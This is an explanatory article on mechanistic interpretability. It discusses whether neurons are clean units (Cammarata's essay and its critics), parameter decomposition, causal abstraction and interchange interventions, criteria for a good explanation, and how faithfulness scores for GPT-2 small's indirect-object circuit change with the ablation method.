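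Similar cases occur in vision models. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a subspace for "rabbit" with the ears in one place and the face in another. For a video of a walking wolf, the activations moved within one subspace as the wolf walked. This suggests but doesn't show that the network uses the wolf's position.

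Whether to divide a network into shapes or directions may depend on what the rest of the network does with them. If a later layer rotates the circle, describing the days as seven unrelated directions leaves out the operation that produces the answer. The circle adds little to the explanation if later layers only detect "Friday".

### Neurons again

Dictionaries were thought to be worth the effort because neurons seemed to be much worse units. In 2026 several groups questioned that comparison, beginning with Arora, Wu and colleagues in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked how many parts a language model needs to do a task when every other part is held at its average activation. If neurons are bad units, the model should need many more neurons than dictionary items.

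The task was subject-verb agreement. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should continue with "have" instead of "has". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to score each part of Llama 3.1 8B by its estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs, then tested the highest-scoring parts on 40 new pairs. With only about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two token positions as two), the model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb. Averaging out those 200 removed almost all of it. Neurons did about as well as dictionary items.

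Earlier comparisons came out differently because they were unfair to neurons. They mostly used the numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream. These are weighted mixtures of the neurons' activations, and their axes have no more significance than those of the residual stream itself. Using the activations themselves, one step earlier, made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each part's effect closed the rest of the gap. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because the network computes their activations directly.

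Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for the steps in a question that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and they could steer the answer by changing those neurons. But we want more from a division than a small number of parts. Two hundred neurons can control the choice of a verb even if each has ten other functions on other inputs.

### *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*

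In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata made the boldest case for neurons, arguing that most have one main job and that the field had misread the evidence against this. He had helped to produce that evidence as a co-author of the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which presented the cat-and-car neuron. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and he now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and OpenAI has held talks with it about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

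Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, because a cat's face tapers to a point and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to the face of a dobermann. This is the right kind of evidence, because a neuron that detected two unrelated things would not be expected to respond to pool tables. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

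*Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the car feature from those dog neurons, and that he knows of no published circuit in which a feature is stored and read back this way.

His broader evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He applied other researchers' architectural improvements for helping deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the smaller networks had coarser features, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network has neurons for many kinds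 of car. If superposition were at work, the smaller networks should instead have had more unrelated features per neuron.

He attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the trained neuron would find two meanings that seem unrelated, because the connection is visible only in the training history.

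### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with published weights, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He contrasts this with a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The newsletter thezvi, which otherwise welcomes Cammarata's essay, points out that the two results aren't directly comparable as a measure of improvement.

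*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation of each neuron and then predict the neuron's activations from that explanation alone. Each neuron's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations, and 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, where 1 is perfect. The new audit tests whether a neuron has one main function.

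| | 2023 | 2026, older model | 2026, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What the researchers counted | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits |
| Standard | The explanation predicts activations well | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The middle column, which Hindustan Times reports, at least uses the same network as the 2023 study, GPT-2 XL. Since that network has not changed, much of the difference seems to come from tools and standards. With a sample of 500, chance alone could move the 70% figure by about four points either way.

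"90% of poles" is also a weaker claim than "90% of neurons". In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. One of them, the gate, first passes through a function similar to relu. The other can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and these are its two poles. A neuron with one role when positive and an unrelated role when negative can therefore count as two successes. That may be fair, since the later layers receive opposite signals in the two cases.

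Cammarata acknowledges how much the score depends on the cutoffs chosen, since counting weaker activations brings in more related topics. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories of voyages in general. He says any single score is only a rough guide, but that early readers felt lost when he left it out.

### How loose may "one job" be?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (quoted in IBTimes UK). He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

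A clever person can usually think of something that any two things share, which is central to the dispute. Thezvi quotes a case in which Cammarata believed he had finally found an arbitrary mixture: a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of scrambled-looking characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. This link is hard to dismiss because the addresses had a definite decoding, which might not have contained "pr". The case of "Iy" and "do it yourself" is different. The history explains why one neuron responds to both, but a researcher who sees the neuron active still doesn't know which one is present.

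A description that is too loose should predict poorly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tests descriptions this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. (Cammarata is a co-author.) AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "something about geography" rules out most random passages.

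In their more demanding simulation test, they switched a neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then put in activations that the judge had predicted token by token from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this undid 73% of the reversible damage. So the descriptions capture about three quarters of what a neuron contributes when it is strongly active.

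When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every run, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons contribute to the model's performance mainly when they are strongly active. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders also applies here, since a small rise in a good model's loss can correspond to a large drop in ability. Losing a rare but important behaviour would also barely change the average loss over ordinary text.

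To find out how many functions a neuron has, the same researchers traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped the cases by similarity. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare second use for tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

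*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It activates in two unrelated contexts but makes the same contribution in both. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result supports Cammarata and comes from outside Goodfire; Shone did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It doesn't show how often a neuron contributes one thing on one occasion and something unrelated on another.

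Other critics doubt that cleaner neurons would help much even if Cammarata is right about them. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. That estimate is compatible with the 90% figure, because one can know the main function of nearly every neuron and still know very little about what millions of them do in combination.

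Nanda illustrates this point in the Hindustan Times with a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but a list of neurons and their individual functions would miss such a combination. The companion paper and the work of Shone and Dunlap address part of Potts's complaint, since they replaced the hunch about single neurons with measurements.

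The autoencoder results on InceptionV1 don't settle the dispute either. They show that a dictionary can split a neuron into cleaner parts, but this could happen without superposition. An autoencoder with enough items would split a real V-shape detector into one item for cats and one for cars if this made its items sparser.

### Dividing the weights

Neurons, directions, dictionaries and shapes are all ways to divide a network's activations. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights, on the view that a network's parts are the mechanisms that do the computation rather than patterns in the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes a version of the method with four steps.

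1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, W = u1v1ᵀ + u2v2ᵀ + u3v3ᵀ + … Each of these components reads the incoming activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Training penalises any difference between the sum and the original weights.
2. For each input, have a small added network give every component an importance g between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each component by a random number between its g and 1, run the network with the altered weights, and penalise any change in the output. A component with an importance of 0 may then be fully present, partly present or absent, and the output should stay the same.
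4. Penalise the total importance, so that as few components as possible count as necessary for each input.

The layer that stores three features in two neurons shows the effect of the fourth step. Its weight matrix has the columns d1, d2 and d3. Two components, one for each neuron, would be enough to add up to this matrix, but the second and third features would then each need both. With one component per feature, an input with a single active feature needs only one of the three, because the other two multiply zeros and removing them changes nothing. The penalty on importance therefore favours the division by feature, even though it has more parts.

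On the XOR network, the same approach gives one part for the first layer, which has two neurons. All four weights from the inputs to the hidden layer are 1, so a single component can count the active inputs by computing x1 + x2 and send the sum to both neurons. The neurons differ only in their biases and output weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms better than an earlier version of the approach. Researchers can't check autoencoders on large language models this way, because nobody knows those models' mechanisms. But small networks are only a modest test. Researchers using the method must also choose settings, such as how heavily to penalise importance, and when a mechanism needs several components, they must decide which ones belong together.

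The main attraction of parameter decomposition may be that it applies to parts of a network without neurons, such as attention layers, which have no axes that stand out the way an MLP's do. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Balsam says he expects no single tool to be best for every part of a network. He regards MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, and would use parameter decomposition for attention and multi-dimensional subspaces for the residual stream.

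## What has to be said to explain a mechanism?

Once researchers have divided a network into parts, they can find out which parts a behaviour depends on. In the two-neuron XOR network, holding h2 at 0 gives the wrong output when both inputs are on and changes nothing otherwise, so the network depends on h2 for that case. This locates the behaviour, but explaining it also requires knowing what h2 responds to and what it does to the output.

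Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that much interpretability research stops at this point. Their example is factual recall, as when a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but a later study found that those layers weren't necessarily the right place to edit a fact. Vilas and colleagues think that researchers may have assigned those layers the wrong operation, because nobody had spelled out step by step how the model reaches its answer. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits were involved in speech, but only understood what each one did after someone proposed the steps of the computation.

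A circuit diagram can have the same gap. An arrow from one component to another doesn't show what the second does with what it receives, though Barez and colleagues treat a circuit as a description of a mechanism. There is also no agreed standard for what else to include. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Most of the candidate definitions come from cognitive science and philosophy.

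### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system has to describe it at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out that algorithm. For a neural network, the lowest level is the arithmetic done with the weights.

| Level | XOR network | Recalling a capital |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Output 1 when exactly one input is on | Given a country and the relation "capital", produce the city |
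| Algorithm | Count the active inputs, then subtract 2 if both are on | Score words that go with the country and words that go with "capital", add the scores, pick the highest |
| Realisation | Two relu neurons and nine weights | Particular layers and their weights |

A description at one level does not determine the one below it. The network relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1) also computes XOR, so it matches the top entry of the XOR column, but it differs from the other two. Anyone with the weights already has the lowest level but usually lacks the algorithm.

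The right-hand column follows Vilas and colleagues, who use factual recall to illustrate what a complete explanation would look like. Their algorithm is a hypothesis based on earlier research. "France" would raise the scores of "Paris", "French" and "Europe", "capital" would raise "Paris", "Rome" and "Tokyo", and "Paris" would win because both raise it. They also add a level between the algorithm and its realisation for the basic operations that make up the algorithm. Here the operation would be a key-value memory, in which a key detects a pattern such as the word "France" and its value raises the scores of associated words. An MLP layer can do this with its two sets of weights, one for the keys and one for the values. The hypothesis therefore predicts what those weights should contain, whereas the claim that "the middle layers matter for facts" does not.

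Even the top level takes some work to describe, because the same behaviour can come from different abilities. A network that separates pictures of cats and dogs from pictures of objects may have a general category of animals, or it may rely on the backgrounds in which animals tend to appear. If it relies on backgrounds, a researcher who assumes it has the general category will look inside the network for something that isn't there.

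### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers of science have a more general account, which they developed mainly for biology. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes a minimal version from Stuart Glennan, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. To explain the phenomenon, one has to describe the parts, what they do, how they interact and how they are organised. For example, an explanation of how blood circulates has to include the heart's contractions and their order as well as its chambers and valves.

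*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this account to neural networks. Researchers break a behaviour down into simpler operations, find the components that perform them, and then, if they can, put the mechanism back together. The last step is the most convincing. Rabiza's example is Cammarata and colleagues' (2021) work on curve-detecting neurons in the image network InceptionV1. They traced the connections back to the input and worked out how early detectors of simple patterns combine into detectors of lines and then of curves. They then used these findings to set the weights of a blank network by hand, which required knowing how the neurons work together as well as which ones are important. The artificial curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did.

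Some philosophers would object that a neural network isn't really a mechanism, because a complete mechanistic explanation has no gaps, and a network is a piece of mathematics that could run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza accepts that explanations of networks are "mechanism sketches", which deliberately leave out the physical details. This seems harmless to me. Every mechanistic explanation stops somewhere, usually at components that researchers in the field don't think need further explanation. Someone who asks why a model answered "Paris" doesn't need to know the hardware's voltages, so leaving them out is a much less serious gap than leaving out what an MLP layer does to the word "France".

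### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn these ideas into a definition. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation concerns the network, not the software around it. A chatbot may search the web before it answers, or choose at random among words to which the network assigns high probability. Explaining those steps belongs to a different field.

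An explanation is "ontic" if the things it mentions really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. Each step in this explanation causes the next, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether.

A causal-mechanistic explanation gives the whole chain of steps from cause to effect. For example, heating a metal rod makes its atoms vibrate more, which increases their average spacing, which lengthens the rod. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" gives a law instead of these steps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions only real things but also gives no steps.

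Falsifiable explanations make predictions that could turn out wrong.

The ontic condition is the hardest to check in a network. If most items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary change when someone retrains it, an explanation that uses those items is in doubt from the start. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply with a version of an old argument for the reality of scientific entities: if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions, it would be a miracle if the things it refers to didn't exist. But nineteenth-century physicists made good predictions with theories of light that included the aether, which does not exist, so predictive success is evidence that an explanation has got something right, though not necessarily its list of parts.

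### Same answers, different steps

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers between 1 and 10. Here are two programs that it might be running:

Program 1: S = a + b, output = S + c

Program 2: T = b + c, output = a + T

The two programs give the same output on all 1,000 possible inputs. So does a third program that looks up the answer in a table with 1,000 rows. On (1, 2, 3), the first program computes the partial sum 3, the second computes the partial sum 5, and the third computes no partial sum.

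Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's. By that standard, all three programs explain the network equally well. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's, over some stated range of inputs. Programs with different steps can also behave differently outside that range. Given an 11, the two programs that add would still add it, while the third would have no row for it.

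Their formal definition compares the explanation's intermediate values with the network's activations layer by layer. This is stricter than necessary, because a network could spread one step over three layers or do two steps in one layer. We need a way to test whether some part of the network plays the role of S, wherever that part is.

### Causal abstraction

The usual way is to exchange values between runs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present a general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. In the version that researchers mostly use, one assigns each internal variable V of the algorithm to its own part H of the network, such as a group of neurons or a subspace, with no overlap between parts. Take an input o, and another input c to copy from. Let A(o; V ← c) be the algorithm's output on o when V has the value it takes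 on c, and let N(o; H ← c) be the network's output on o when H has the activations it takes on c. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N over a set of input pairs if

A(o; V ← c) = N(o; H ← c) for every pair (o, c) in the set.

With several variables, the equation must hold whether we exchange one of them or several at once. Such an exchange is usually called an interchange intervention, the term *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two sides of the equation agree. If c and o are the same input, the exchange changes nothing and the equation only requires equal outputs, so behavioural faithfulness is a special case.

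*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the method with the example of adding three numbers. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a network implements Program 1 and that a particular part of the network represents S. On (1, 2, 3), the program and the network both output 6. She then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but replaces that part's activations with the ones it had on (4, 5, 6). Making the same change in the program raises S from 3 to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the program outputs 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12, even though neither input sums to 12.

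One match like this doesn't establish which sum the part holds. Every number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than in (1, 2, 3), so the sum of any two rises by 6, and a part that held b + c would also give 12. Copying from (2, 4, 7) instead distinguishes b + c from the proposed sum.

| What the exchanged part contributes to the output | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (2, 4, 7) |
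|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

With 1,000 inputs there are a million ordered pairs, and a computer can try them all. If the network matches Program 1 on every pair, then the rest of the network uses this part exactly as the program uses S, which a probe alone couldn't establish. For example, it makes no difference whether the copied activations come from an input that starts with 4 and 5 or from one that starts with 1 and 8.

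The match doesn't show how the network obtains a + b. It could add the two numbers, or it could look up the sum for each of the 100 possible pairs. To find out which, the researcher would have to propose a more detailed algorithm, with variables for the steps inside the addition, and exchange those too. She has also tested only numbers up to 10.

The match between a proposed algorithm and a real language model is rarely perfect. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The paper considers five hypotheses about what each layer holds: the three numbers separately, one of the three possible pair sums with the remaining number, or the total. It scores each hypothesis by its interchange intervention accuracy, but this score is ambiguous when the match is only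 partial. An accuracy of 80%, for example, could mean that the network follows the algorithm on most inputs and does something else on the rest, or that it always does something slightly different. The paper therefore combines several algorithms into one explanation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximate causal abstraction as the realistic aim for large models generally.

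Researchers also have to find the part of the network that corresponds to S, which is seldom a single neuron. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes a common method, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a matrix to pick out the subspace where exchanges best reproduce the algorithm's outputs. Because the search selects for agreement with the algorithm, it somewhat favors the hypothesis. Some researchers argue that with no limits on the search, causal abstraction becomes too permissive to be informative.

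Researchers can also use the method to compare algorithms when they already know something about the representation. The circular representation of the days of the week would suit an algorithm that rotates, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* argues that Llama, Meta's family of language models, uses ordinary base-10 addition to solve problems about cyclic concepts.

### What makes one true explanation better than another?

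Any network is a causal abstraction of itself. If we match every neuron to itself, every exchange gives matching results, and the "explanation" is the full list of weights we started with. Faithfulness alone can't make Program 1 a better explanation than that list.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect the qualities that philosophers of science have proposed for choosing between theories, and give formulas for most of them. They did this because two teams had published explanations of the same model that both looked valid but described incompatible mechanisms.

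Simplicity is the obvious quality to look for in an explanation, and one can measure it by the number of things the explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that would produce it. The choice matters for sparse autoencoders. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, researchers who minimised the number of bits, instead of using the usual sparsity penalty, kept features from splitting needlessly into several items and got a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

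A precise explanation rules out many possibilities. Its precision is the average log-probability it gives to the data it leads us to expect. An explanation that allows only one output has a precision of 0 bits, and one that leaves eight outputs equally likely has a precision of −3 bits. Precision is separate from accuracy, which is the probability the explanation gave to what happened, so "the output will be 12" is precise but inaccurate if the network outputs 9.

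Unification is the extent to which an explanation connects observations that would otherwise be separate. Suppose that, under one explanation, a single circuit answers questions about capitals in both English and French, and the circuit has an even chance of working. Then the model gets both answers right with probability 1/2. If the two answers were independent, each with the same chance of being right, that probability would be 1/4. The shared circuit doubles the probability that both answers are right, a gain of one bit.

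The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed "scope" as a virtue, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as another name for unification. They use "fruitfulness" for a related quality, an explanation's success on data that nobody had seen when it was made. The table of 1,000 sums is correct for every input it covers but can't be applied to any others.

They also want explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance of accuracy and complexity. Adding "except when the prompt mentions Tuesday" to a good explanation makes it longer without making it more accurate. If such additions help, the explanation was probably not right.

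By these standards, current circuit research does well on causal detail and testability but badly on unification. Researchers usually find one circuit for one task, then start again on the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features this way to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. Induction heads are among the exceptions. These attention components continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and they seem to play a part in many tasks.

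Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that these qualities are signs that an explanation is true, as well as convenient. I'm less sure of this for neural networks, because training rewards correct outputs and may not favour an algorithm that is simple to describe. The qualities also can't always decide between two explanations. Program 1 and Program 2 are equally simple, precise and general, so we need the exchanges to find out which one the network uses.

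### Parts that add up to the whole

An explanation can describe each part correctly and still fail to explain the whole. The critics made this complaint about lists of neurons and their functions. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a workshop paper, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to define explanation in a way that excludes such cases. They require that the descriptions of the parts, combined according to how the parts are wired together, give the behaviour of the whole network. Each description must also be detailed enough that someone could rebuild the part's function from it, to within a chosen error. "This layer computes a mathematical function" is true but too vague to meet this requirement. Among the explanations that meet both requirements, they prefer the one with the shortest description length.

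A small classifier illustrates the length calculation. It takes 64 input numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight adds 8 bits to the length, and each box or wire in the diagram adds 16.

| Way of dividing the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block from all inputs to all outputs | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| An animal part and a colour part that share an intermediate result | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
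| The same, but the colour part no longer reads the shared result | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last division gives the shortest description. It is also the easiest to understand, because we can now explain how the classifier recognises colours without mentioning animals. Gauderis and colleagues point out that the number of bits assigned to each box or wire is arbitrary and that the direction of the change matters more. But the direction also depends on that number. If each box or wire took 75 bits instead of 16, the single block would have the shortest description.

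The main thing Gauderis and colleagues add to causal abstraction is a way to look for explanations. An interchange intervention tests a proposed algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. Gauderis and colleagues start from the network, look for a way to divide it that makes it shorter to describe, and hope to derive candidate algorithms from that division. Researchers can then test these with interchange interventions.

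The proposal has two weaknesses. First, unless every part's description is exact, small errors in many parts can add up, so the description of the whole must be checked separately. Second, the total length should include whatever extra description is needed to relate each part to concepts that people understand. Gauderis and colleagues accept that this extra length is subjective and concentrate on the rest. They assume that whatever makes a network shorter to describe will usually make it easier to understand, which held for the animals and colours but is a conjecture for anything larger.

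## How is an explanation tested, and can several pass?

One of the most studied explanations of a language model's behaviour is an account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributes this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads. The paper also proposes ways to score such an explanation, and later researchers have used the same circuit to test how reliable those scores are.

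### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers, each with 12 attention heads. At every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and copies in information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. Researchers say the head "attends" to those tokens.

Wang and colleagues generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the model's preference by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it was higher in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only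 if the right name also scores higher than every other token.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a test sentence, but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names ("When Anna and Paul went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to"). If the preference for the right name fell, that head mattered. They then looked in the same way for the earlier heads on which it depended. The circuit they arrived at has three main steps:

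1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record the position of the repeated name. Others produce the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John".
2. At the last word, "to", four heads pick up this signal from the second "John" and reduce the attention that later heads give to "John". Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads (S for subject).
3. Three later heads, the name movers, therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

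They checked the copying separately by calculating what a name mover head would write to the output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Other heads complicate the account. Two lower the score of the name they attend to. Knocking out all the name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

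### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. They did the same for the circuit's own heads at tokens where they had no role in the explanation. The average removes information about which name is which, but keeps whatever is the same in every sentence, such as the fact that a name comes next. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, which fell from 3.56 to 3.10. This score measures behavioural faithfulness, since it compares only outputs.

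A network with every candidate part switched off may still do better than zero on some tasks, and a circuit shouldn't get credit for that. Many researchers therefore subtract the score of this "empty" circuit:

score = (circuit − empty) / (full network − empty)

In an invented example, the full network has a logit difference of 3.5, the circuit 3.1 and the empty circuit 0.5. The score is (3.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.87. Without subtracting the empty circuit's value, it would be 3.1 / 3.5 = 0.89. If the empty circuit's logit difference were 2.5, the corrected score would be 0.60.

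High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the network uses. Suppose a network has two separate routes to the right answer, each sufficient alone. A circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we now knock out that route in both the circuit and the full network, the circuit fails while the network carries on with the other. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if this never happens. For every set K of parts in the circuit C, removing K should leave C and the full network M with similar scores:

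|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small, where F is the average logit difference.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested a sample. The gaps were small when they removed heads at random or one functional group at a time, but reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole preference, when they picked heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't say what the sets had in common.

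A minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts. Wang and colleagues tested each part of their circuit by removing a set of other parts first, then removing the part itself. For every part, they found some set for which this second step changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low bar. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to several published circuits and found that two of them could each lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

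The criteria can also conflict. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the full model, while the larger circuit came within 0.46. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation, but it did much worse on completeness when the researchers removed heads at random.

They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, it should struggle when both names occur twice. The researchers added a sentence about Mary after the pair is introduced and before John gives her something. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the mistake. One could have guessed this without studying the circuit, as Wang and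 colleagues admit, but the prediction could easily have failed.

None of these scores cover the MLP layers, which the researchers left running throughout. Knocking out every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit explains at most what the attention heads contribute.

### How the method of ablation changes the score

Researchers can switch off, or ablate, part of a network in several ways. They can set its output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input (resampling). They can change a head's output for every later component or only along particular connections. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies of this kind and found that no two had used exactly the same method. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with reasonable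 variations of the method. Some variations produced scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did, and others produced scores below 0%.

| Change from the original method | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample from one three-name sentence instead of averaging | Lower, though not reliably so for connections |
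| Ablate at every token position, not only where the circuit gives a head no role | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The last row concerns only arithmetic. As an invented example, suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average first, the circuit's average is 2 and the model's is 2.25, which gives a score of 89%. If we take percentages first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Real scores on individual sentences did vary this much, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. They concluded that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many single sentences.

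The most awkward result is the median score in the first row, which was well over 100%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular tokens, so that row's test, which ablates all other connections at those tokens, should be the fairest.

Some of these choices have no correct answer, because they change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection doesn't seem to matter. Setting the connection to zero destroys the information, and the network fails. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits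 against the circuit defined by zero ablation. The methods relied on resampling, so they seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and for the correct answer, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

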